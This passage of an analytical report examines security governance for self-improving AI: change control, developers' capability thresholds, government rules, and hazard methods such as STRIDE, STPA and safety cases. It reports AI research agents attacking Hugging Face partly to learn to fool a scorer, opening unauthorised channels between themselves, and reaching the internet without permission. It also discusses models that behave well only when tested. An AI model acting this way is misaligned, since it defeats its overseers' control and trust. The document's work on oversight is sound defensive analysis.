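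Step 3 could change too, with the hospital's security chief approving limits in advance instead of judging each version from scratch. Such limits could include a maximum miss rate, no new permissions and no new data sources. Software would then install versions that stay within the limits and refer the rest to a person. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration already lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI get a plan of future changes approved and then make those changes without a new application.

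Advance approval saves time, but frequent changes give errors more chances to get through. Suppose one version in 20 has a serious fault and testing catches 90 percent of these faults. Each new version then has a 0.5 percent chance of introducing an undetected fault. If these chances are independent, the yearly chance of at least one such fault is 2 percent with four updates a year, 23 percent with weekly updates and 84 percent with daily updates. To keep the yearly risk constant, the hospital would have to improve its testing as it updated the model more often.

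Reviewers may also run out of time. If a thorough review takes three working days, one reviewer can keep up with weekly versions. If the agents produce a version every day, 21 arrive in three weeks and the reviewer finishes five. The hospital could reasonably review only the latest version each time. Its alarm model would then be a few days behind the newest one, which is a minor drawback compared with losing change control. A similar delay might matter much more to an AI developer racing its competitors, and change control fails if the developer installs versions that nobody has reviewed.

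A more fundamental failure occurs when the things the reviewer relies on also change. So far, the training agents have stayed the same and people have written the tests. Suppose instead that each new model helps train the next generation of agents, and those agents write the tests. A fault in one version could then make the test less likely to catch the same fault in the next. The fingerprint would still match and the records would be complete, but nobody would have good reason to trust the approvals they documented.

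The hospital could delay this by keeping some tests secret from the agents and some old models unchanged for comparison. Secrecy is a sensible precaution because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and METR thinks they did so partly to learn how to fool a scorer. But the tests must also be hard enough to reveal what the new system can do, and people need time to write harder ones. Change control can therefore keep working as progress accelerates if someone keeps improving the tests. Under runaway progress, people can still use change control to refuse a change, but they can no longer judge in time whether the change is safe.

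### The case for extending existing frameworks

Existing frameworks are worth keeping partly because they give people a common language. A hospital's security staff, suppliers and auditors, for example, already know what a baseline is, so a supplier of AI agents can explain its controls without teaching them a new system. Megas and colleagues say their profile is not meant to replace existing frameworks, and they want it to help AI specialists and security teams understand each other. For attacks specific to AI, they refer readers to outside catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists.

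The renaming makes this slightly harder because US agencies now write "SI" where ISO and ETSI write "AI". Mondaq warns that federal terminology could diverge from international standards, state laws and companies' own rules. The inconvenience is mostly administrative for now, but if Congress gave "Super Intelligence" a different scope from AI, a company might need two lists of the systems its controls must cover.

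Existing frameworks also allow outside checks. An auditor can ask the hospital for its approved baseline, choose ten changes at random and see whether someone assessed each one. An accredited body can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate shows that the organisation has a working process for managing AI, not that its AI is safe, but this still tells an outsider more than a general promise to be careful.

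Some frameworks also have legal force. US federal agencies must apply SP 800-53 controls to their information systems, and contracts can impose similar duties on suppliers. A new overlay can therefore build on existing duties, while a new framework would need someone to adopt it first. Voluntary guidance such as the CSF becomes binding when a law or contract requires it.

The 2026 incidents partly support this case, because ordinary controls could have prevented several of them. The profile already recommends that organisations give agents only the permissions they need and restrict or isolate agents that can run code. A developer that followed this advice strictly could avoid many similar incidents without a new theory of AI.

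But extending a framework can be slow. NIST published a concept paper for the profile in February 2025. Megas and colleagues followed with the preliminary draft in December, and NIST held three more working sessions in April and May 2026. In October it was still reviewing comments. If abilities doubled every four months, they would have grown 32-fold in those 20 months. The delay matters more for advice about particular attacks than for general advice, such as limiting permissions, which stays useful longer. This suggests that NIST should separate the two, so that it can update the advice about attacks without reopening the general advice.

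### Whom the frameworks protect

The more serious objection is that most security frameworks help an organisation protect itself. Under the CSF, an organisation identifies threats to its own operations and decides how much risk it will tolerate. This works reasonably well for a hospital, which suffers much of the damage when its computers fail, but less well for a developer whose AI could harm people with no connection to the company.

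Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of an incident that would cost it $20 million and cost everyone else $500 million. A control would halve that chance for $1 million a year. The control would reduce the developer's expected loss by only $100,000 a year, so a developer that counts only its own losses would reject it, even if it followed its risk process perfectly. But the control would reduce society's total expected loss by $2.6 million a year, so rejecting it would be the wrong decision for the public.

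Risks that developers accept separately also add up. If ten developers each accept an independent 1 percent yearly chance of causing a public disaster, the public faces a nearly 10 percent yearly chance of at least one. Each developer may be within its own risk tolerance, but no developer's assessment includes the total.

The frameworks give some consideration to people outside the organisation. The CSF mentions risks to individuals, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect people and society. The AI RMF goes further. When severe harm is already happening or a catastrophic risk is present, it calls for organisations to stop development and deployment safely until they can manage the risk.

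This provision would apply to self-improving AI even though the AI RMF never mentions it. But the AI RMF is voluntary and does not prescribe a level of tolerable risk, so the developer decides whether a risk is catastrophic and whether it can manage it. A developer that expects a rival to continue has a strong reason to judge the risk acceptable. A regulator or a major customer could set the limit, but would have to define it precisely enough for outsiders to tell when the developer had exceeded it.

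## Capability thresholds in the frameworks of developers and governments

AI developers and governments have tried to set such limits with *capability thresholds*, levels of AI ability that require stronger safeguards. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer must have stated safeguards in place before taking the next step. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the original reasoning for this if-then rule. When the company wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs, and nobody knew when more dangerous abilities would arrive. An if-then rule doesn't require predicting when an ability will arrive, but the developer has to notice when a model has it.

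The "next step" can be public release, use inside the company or further training. The choice matters for self-improving AI because a model can help build its successor without being released.

### Three definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research:

| Framework | Threshold | Ability | Security that follows |
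|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | OpenAI's own "High" security standard |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Critical | Either a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Stop further development until OpenAI has defined safeguards that are good enough |
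| Anthropic, version 3.3 (May 2026) | Automated R&D | Either replaces all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Central records of critical development work, which AI searches for threats; research into much stronger security |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Acceleration, level 1 | AI has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | Roughly RAND's SL3 |
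| Google DeepMind | Automation, level 1 | Does all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Roughly RAND's SL4 |

OpenAI and Anthropic both measure the speed of progress but set very different thresholds. A laboratory that made four years of progress in one year would be far over Anthropic's threshold but still under OpenAI's fivefold one. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, estimates that about three years of progress could accumulate before the fivefold test triggers. At five times the old pace, three years of progress takes about seven months, so the estimate depends on what OpenAI means by "several months", which it has not specified. The critique also objects that OpenAI never defines a generation of models.

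In OpenAI's defence, its framework would also class a superhuman research agent as Critical, and such an agent might appear before the fivefold speed-up had lasted for months. The critique instead proposes a single threshold, which would require stopping once AI succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two months. This would be clearer, but testing for it would require much longer tasks than researchers have now. The longest task in AISI's cyber suite takes an expert twelve hours.

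Anthropic defines doubling as "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years ...". In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that this refers to the abilities of AI models, not the productivity of researchers. The two can differ greatly. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR estimated that progress had only doubled. A threshold based on productivity would have been reached much earlier, but on much weaker evidence.

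Google DeepMind's security requirements are the easiest to compare with other companies' because they refer to RAND's security levels, and RAND describes the attacker that each level should stop. OpenAI uses its own standard. Anthropic separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It cites RAND's doubts about SL5, the highest security level, as an example.

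The frameworks also cover different dangers. OpenAI has thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's August 2026 risk report left cyber risk out of its core threat models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough to include, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice. That seems right especially for self-improvement, because an attacker who alters a research agent could affect the models it helps build.

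### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic found its earlier research threshold hard to apply even before AI progress doubled. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and subjective. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey with few respondents and coarse questions, and METR thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

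In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR compared the public report with a private version and calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

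The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. METR later estimated 1.9 from benchmark scores, and if its confidence interval is treated roughly as a probability range, there was about a 40 percent chance that the true figure exceeded 2. At 40 percent, a developer that waits for proof would do nothing, while another with the same threshold and data that acts on any chance above 10 percent would already have strengthened its safeguards.

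Under the policy, it must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling in the pace of progress, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

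On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. In October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. Anthropic based its November determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. In its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.

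These statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act when it "observes or expects" a doubling. This provision is sensible, since benchmark scores show the results of finished research, but outsiders cannot check what Anthropic expects. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration the company expects from them.

Anthropic has done some of what it planned for this point. By October it had an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, and it judged the system at least as good as all its bug bounty participants combined (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*). According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company has also delayed training its next leading model from November to January. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security, has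 fixed over 18,000 internal security issues, and has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

### The pledge to pause

That delay was voluntary, because Anthropic no longer has a firm commitment to pause. Until February 2026 it had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0 of its policy dropped the pledge. Under that version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit, which it could already do.

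Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often left a "zone of ambiguity" in which it could not show that a risk was either low or high. The US government had become less interested in regulating AI, and one company could not achieve the strictest safeguards alone. The company could have kept its old promises by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined their purpose. It now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them instead of making hard commitments.

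This is more honest than keeping a promise the company expected to break. But a threshold is most useful when it is hard to obey, and Anthropic had loosened its rules before. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third, then released Claude Opus 4 at the third level in 2025 without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that a later policy had replaced the promise and that it had defined the fourth level's capability thresholds. In the month of the release, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its third-level security had to stop.

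OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every developer has such a clause, a release by the least careful one can lead all the others to weaken their requirements.

### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical cyber level

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

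Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were at the High level. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which was still in development. It published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August. The company had imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full cyber abilities.

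The threshold changed OpenAI's actions, and the company acted before it was certain. But OpenAI itself decided that its new safeguards were good enough, less than four weeks after first raising the possibility. It probably had to work out much of its response in that time, since *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in 2025 that the company had not yet specified its safeguards for Critical models.

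The Hugging Face incident revealed a different gap in OpenAI's framework. The company promises not to deploy very capable models without sufficient safeguards, but the research model behind most of the attack had never been deployed. Under the 2025 framework, High systems need safeguards before deployment, and only Critical systems also need them during development, according to The Decoder. After the incident, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules and was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Training is the right place to strengthen them, because a model that does AI research does most of that work before anyone outside the company can use it.

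### Public rules

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, and put in place defences that meet it. The attackers must include both insiders, and outsiders who do not work for a state. The Code treats a model that copies itself or commits sabotage as an insider threat, but NIST's list of adversaries does not. Signatories have five days to report a serious security breach, such as the copying of model weights.

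The Code does not set a minimum level on RAND's scale, so two signatories can choose different security goals. It also exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This exemption makes sense for theft but less for tampering, since an old model may still be writing training data for a new one.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets the Code and Californian law. The framework has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It has no separate tier for self-improvement, although the company's voluntary framework does.

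California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their thresholds and explain how they protect unreleased weights against theft and alteration, including by insiders. They must also describe how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require such reports within 72 hours. Both states can hold a developer to the rules it publishes, but the developer still decides how high to set its thresholds.

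The US federal government has chosen a voluntary scheme. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then determines which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

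Keeping the test secret prevents developers from training their models on its questions, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether models have reached the test's ceiling. The scheme measures only cyber ability, and its 30-day review comes just before release, so a developer could use a model for months of AI research before the review began. Thirty days would be reasonable under steady progress, since abilities that double every four months would grow by about 19 percent in that time, but they would double during the review if the doubling time fell to one month.

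The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that major developers could decline to take part in the voluntary scheme, that the criteria could be too narrow, and that the review could be too short. A federal store of sensitive details about AI models could become a target. The Service also contrasts the voluntary scheme with the administration's decision to make Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. A developer that knows the government can do this may not feel entirely free to refuse to take part.

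The most useful parts of the order for a hospital may be its calls for a clearinghouse to check newly found flaws and coordinate patches, and for agencies to help rural hospitals and other critical services get security tools. But the order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how the government would pay for the clearinghouse.

### Routine development or self-improvement?

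No rule about self-improvement can work unless people can recognise it. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of a series on the subject, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. The question about configurations is promising because the danger depends on what a laboratory allows a model to do as well as on the model's ability.

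Suppose AI writes 90 percent of the code at one laboratory, but people choose the experiments and approve each new model. At another, AI writes half the code but also chooses the experiments, trains its successor and approves it. Under a threshold based on the share of code, the first laboratory would count as more dangerous, even though a fault in the second laboratory's AI could pass into its successor without human review.

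*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) finds that no publicly disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. It also finds no systematic reporting on how much research AI does or how much computing power it directs. Without such reports, a regulator could not tell the two laboratories apart. Research agents have an insider's access to code, data and models, so Sarma and colleagues consider them a security problem already, whether or not their work counts as self-improvement.

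Some people worry that rules about self-improvement will be too broad. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, describes "weak recursion", in which a technology is a key input into its own production. AI researchers have long used AI to improve AI, and the article objects to treating all such use as dangerous. It supports narrower laws against letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight.

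It makes sense to apply the strictest rules when people give up control of AI development, but speed creates a security problem even when people remain in charge. If AI assistance halves the time between models, reviewers have half as long to test each one, even if people still approve every experiment. A regulator could use two thresholds, one for the pace of progress and another for how much control people have given up. Crossing the first could trigger more frequent testing, and crossing the second could mean the developer has to stop.

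In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that governments set a threshold in advance for when automated research would pose severe risks. If a developer exceeded it, incentives would encourage the developer to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't certain that slowing AI development would do more good than harm, so they favour preparations that would have few downsides if the risk never materialises.

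### Ability is not risk

Capability thresholds are limited because capability is only one part of a risk, as SaferAI's researchers also pointed out. The same model is much less dangerous if nobody can steal it, only trusted staff can use it, and its agents cannot reach the internet. In its review of Anthropic, for example, METR found that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, but agreed with the company that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

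Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that a threshold is supposed to give early warning, and that it can do this without measuring how much harm would follow. Developers also now publish more than assessments of ability. Anthropic's risk reports, for example, combine what models can do, how they might cause harm, and which safeguards are working. But a combined assessment leaves more room for judgment, which makes it easier for a developer under commercial pressure to reach the conclusion it prefers.

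### Tests that run out

AI models' abilities are becoming harder to test. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated. Slower studies don't necessarily help. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial of whether AI helps people do biological work, but the results were ambiguous, and the company found that developers release more powerful models before such studies finish.

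When a saturated test can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, a developer can respond by taking extra precautions, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic did with its third safety level. This works once or twice, but if a developer reaches every level because it couldn't rule out the ability, the levels no longer help it decide which safeguards a particular model needs.

A threshold for the pace of progress avoids part of this problem because the pace has no upper limit. But Anthropic's estimate of the pace depends on benchmark scores, so it still requires tests hard enough to show improvement.

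### Who grades the developer

Developers write the thresholds, run most of the tests and interpret the results. According to the critique of OpenAI's red line, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for every tracked danger except self-improvement. A developer may have to delay a product if it decides that a threshold has been crossed, so it has an incentive to decide that it hasn't.

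Outside review is improving, but developers still control much of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic heavily redacted METR's study of acceleration, but that METR could still report that the company's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration.

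Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show rivals how to go faster. This is a legitimate security concern, since research secrets are among a developer's most valuable assets. But it justifies showing the evidence to a regulator in confidence, rather than letting the company decide what its examiner may report.

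Leaders of both companies now favour outside enforcement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks voluntary frameworks may have to become widely mandated standards involving independent auditors, governments or international bodies (Kumari (2026), in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*). Amodei has proposed a law that would let regulators block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. Either measure would also bind competitors, so a developer would lose less ground to them by admitting that it had crossed a threshold.

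### Crossing a threshold between tests

Even an honest developer with a good test can run it too late. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, and extended the interval to six months so that its staff would not have to rush. The longer interval was reasonable when models improved slowly, but it gives a fast-improving model more time to cross a threshold unnoticed.

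The usual remedy is a *safety margin*: the developer acts at a lower level of ability than the one it considers dangerous. Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests for this purpose. If i is the number of months between tests, p the number needed to put safeguards in place, and d the doubling time, the warning level has to be below the dangerous level by a factor of:

M = 2^((i + p)/d)

This allows for a model that reaches the warning level just after a test. Suppose the safeguards take six months, as the SL5 Task Force plans for its changeover. The required margins are:

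| Doubling time | Tests every three months | Continuous testing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 months | 23 | 8 |
| 1 month | 512 | 64 |

Continuous testing helps considerably, but it removes only the wait for the next test. With a one-month doubling time, the developer would still have to act when its models had a sixty-fourth of the dangerous ability, and few tests could measure that difference reliably. Anthropic's early policy also called for a sixfold buffer in the scaling of its models. In 2024 the company admitted that it could not confidently predict with its techniques how much ability such a buffer covered.

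Preparing the safeguards in advance reduces the required margin much more. If a developer tests continuously and can switch on stronger security in two weeks, a one-month doubling time requires a margin of only 1.4. Safety margins can work under accelerating progress if the developer builds most of its defences before it needs them. Under runaway progress, even two weeks could span several doublings, so the developer would have to switch the safeguards on before the run began, without waiting for a test to show they were needed.

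## Threat modelling, hazard analysis and safety cases

To have safeguards running before a training run begins, a developer must work out what could go wrong in a system that doesn't exist yet, so records of past attacks help only a little. Engineers have methods for this that start from a system's parts, who can access them, and who or what controls them. *Threat modelling* looks for ways to attack the system. *Hazard analysis* looks for ways it could cause harm, with or without an attacker. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

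Threat modelling, hazard analysis and safety cases don't require an estimate of AI's doubling time, which is an advantage because nobody knows how fast AI will improve. However, it is hard to maintain the accurate system description they depend on when the system rewrites itself.

### Looking for ways to attack

Two Microsoft engineers, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, devised STRIDE in 1999. The analyst draws a diagram of a system's parts and the data that flows between them, then checks each part for six kinds of attack:

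| Kind of attack | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| **S**poofing (pretending to be someone else) | An agent reports test results under another agent's name |
| **T**ampering | An intruder changes the training data |
| **R**epudiation (denying an action) | Nobody can establish which agent changed the training code |
| **I**nformation disclosure | The model weights leak |
| **D**enial of service | A flood of requests stops the monitoring program |
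| **E**levation of privilege (gaining permissions) | An agent gets permission to install its own changes |

The six kinds apply to people and software alike, so the method can include AI agents unchanged. But the diagram contains only the connections the analyst knows about. OpenAI meant to isolate its test agents from one another, so a diagram of the test would have had no line between them, and the analyst would have had no reason to examine the messages they exchanged.

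An *attack tree*, which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised in the same year, starts from a single goal, such as stealing model weights. Its branches are the ways to reach that goal, and each branch divides into the steps it requires. Suppose a thief could either bribe an administrator for $200,000, or find an unknown software flaw for $400,000 and copy the weights unnoticed for another $50,000. The bribe is cheaper, so the developer should begin by vetting its administrators. If AI cuts the cost of finding the flaw to $40,000, the break-in costs $90,000 and becomes the cheaper route. The analyst only has to update that one number, because the structure of the tree stays the same.

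The analyst can get ideas for the branches from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which sorts the methods attackers have used into tactics (aims, such as getting into a network) and techniques (ways of achieving those aims). Murray and colleagues used it to divide attacks into steps and found that AI helped attackers more with three tactics (getting in, running code and doing the final damage) than with the other eleven. ATLAS, a companion catalogue, covers attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning training data, and includes demonstrations by researchers as well as real attacks.

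A catalogue of observed techniques lags behind attackers because an analyst can only write up a technique after someone has used it and someone else has noticed. OpenAI's agents began leaving each other notes in May 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in in mid-July. Even if MITRE had added an entry that day, it would have come two months after the behaviour began.

A new kind of attacker may use old techniques. The GTG-1002 group relied on common security tools, and ATT&CK describes most of what such tools do, so it would have helped a defender decide which activity to record. It would have been much less useful for predicting that hundreds of AI agents would attack a company to learn how a test was scored.

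Lists based on expert judgment can do better here. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a list of the top ten risks for AI agents in December 2025, seven months before the attack on Hugging Face. Most entries concern outsiders who hijack an agent or misuse its tools, but the last is "rogue agents". Analysts can use such an entry as a reminder to consider whether an agent might go rogue, though they can't learn from it where in a particular system that might happen.

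### Looking for failures

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), an engineer lists each way each component of a system could fail and what would follow. The engineer then usually scores each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the scores. If a monitoring program crashes, staff notice at once, so the failure might score 8 × 4 × 2 = 64. If the program keeps running but misses harmful behaviour, the failure might score 8 × 4 × 9 = 288. The combined score has some of the same faults as a risk matrix, but it directs attention to silent failures.

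A *fault tree* works backwards from one bad event to its possible causes. An "or" gate means that any one of several causes is enough, and an "and" gate means that all of them must occur together. Suppose a harmful change reaches the successor only if both the automated tests and a reviewing model miss it. The engineer multiplies the two probabilities at this "and" gate, which is correct only if the mistakes are independent. If the same model wrote the tests and does the reviewing, the tests and the review may miss the same changes. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, which a fault tree can include only if someone thinks of it.

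Analysts use both methods mainly to look for something that breaks. In the 2026 incidents, the agents' software worked, and much of the trouble came from the combination of agents, test conditions and slow human responses. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, focuses on such combinations. Mylius (2025) explains in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that STPA treats harm as the result of inadequate control. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent.

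### STPA on a self-improvement loop

Suppose a developer lets its current model build the next one. Some copies of the model propose changes to the successor's data, training code and tests. Other copies try out each change, and a merging agent adds the changes that pass. A human release team can stop the process.

The analysis begins with *losses*, the outcomes that the developer and others find unacceptable. Examples might be the developer no longer being able to trust or correct its models, the successor damaging an outsider's systems, or someone stealing the weights. A *hazard* is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. One hazard is that the successor goes into use with a harmful tendency that its tests can't detect. Negating this hazard gives the constraint that the successor must not go into use with such a tendency.

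The analyst then maps who controls what, and on what information:

| Controller | What it can do | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Release team | Start, stop or undo a training run | Alarms and a weekly summary |
| Merging agent | Accept or reject a change | Test results and a description of the change |
| Testing agents | Choose and run tests | The behaviour of a small trial model |
| Proposing agents | Write changes | Results of earlier changes |

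For every action in the middle column, the analyst considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. The merging agent's power to accept a change gives these:

- *Not taking the action:* the agent fails to accept a repair to a broken monitor.
- *Taking it when it causes a hazard:* the agent accepts a change to the successor together with a change to the tests that would have caught a fault in it.
- *Wrong time or order:* the agent accepts a change before the tests have finished.
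- *Wrong duration:* the agent leaves an approval open too long, and later edits go in under it.

It is dangerous for the merging agent to accept changes to the successor and its tests together, because nobody has run the old tests on the successor. The agent must therefore not accept a change to the tests until the release team has run the old ones on the successor.

Finally, the analyst works out how the merging agent could break this constraint, even without an attacker. A proposing agent might honestly describe the new tests as a way to save time, and the merging agent might accept the description. The release team might not notice, because the agents that write its weekly summary consider test changes routine. The developer could therefore deny all the agents permission to alter the tests, and have the release team check the record of changes directly. NIST's categories would require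 the analyst to classify the merging agent as an adversary or an accident, but this method does not.

### Published applications

Mylius applied STPA to a published scenario in which an AI company gives a research agent of unknown trustworthiness access to confidential code and the web. The analysis covers the risk that the agent leaks the code. Mylius found that most of the actions people and software could take to control the agent were unsafe in several ways. For example, staff might shut the agent down too late, or a human auditor might approve malicious work. Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss, whereas AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but describe no systematic method.

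One of the 18 hazards in the analysis was that an agent would create unauthorised communication channels, which OpenAI's agents did the following year. STPA deserves only part of the credit for anticipating this, because Mylius took the hazards from an assumed threat model. The analysis begins after the developer has finished testing its safeguards, so it doesn't cover an agent that helps to build its own successor. It also relies partly on a weaker model that the company trusts to monitor the stronger one, and each generation of self-improvement could widen the gap between them.

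*From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapted STPA into a guideline called PHASE and found that it could reveal sources of harm in both the development and the use of AI. There is better evidence that STPA helps prevent problems in practice for ordinary software. Mylius describes a pilot study at Google on the reliability of online services, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found a number of defects. Google estimated that finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

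STPA gives no probabilities, so a developer can't use it to decide which of several hundred unsafe actions to deal with first. *Probabilistic risk assessment*, which the nuclear industry uses, assigns probabilities to the causes in a tree. SaferAI's researchers drew on it for their nine models of cyberattacks, whose totals were very uncertain. It would be sensible to use STPA to find the scenarios, then rank them with numerical estimates where these exist.

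### Claims, arguments and evidence

Showing that a system is safe enough to use takes more than a list of hazards. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to do this. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes them as a way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough both to develop and to deploy.

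A safety case has a main claim, smaller claims that together support it, and evidence for each. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this structure to cyber ability. Its main claim is that a model lacks the ability to cause unacceptable cyber harm. The template breaks this claim down by the ways the model could help an attacker, and derives from each the tasks the model would have to be able to do. The evidence is that the model failed when tested on those tasks.

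AISI's simulated company network could supply such evidence. The simulation is easier to attack than a well-defended company, so a developer could argue that a model that failed there would also fail against harder targets, provided the testers had given it enough computing power and good enough tools. Mythos Preview completed the simulation, so its developer cannot make this argument. A developer whose model can do the dangerous tasks has to base its safety case on safeguards instead. OpenAI has to do this for GPT-6 Astra, whose release depends on refusals and restricted access.

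Arguments from safeguards are harder to support because a model might behave well only when it recognises a test. According to Mylius, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks AI companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that justify high confidence, because they will struggle to achieve enough security and handle models that scheme against them.

### OpenAI's call for safety cases

On 28 September 2026, after its agents had twice reached the internet without permission, OpenAI proposed rules for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star".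 The company doubts that safety cases for AI training can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

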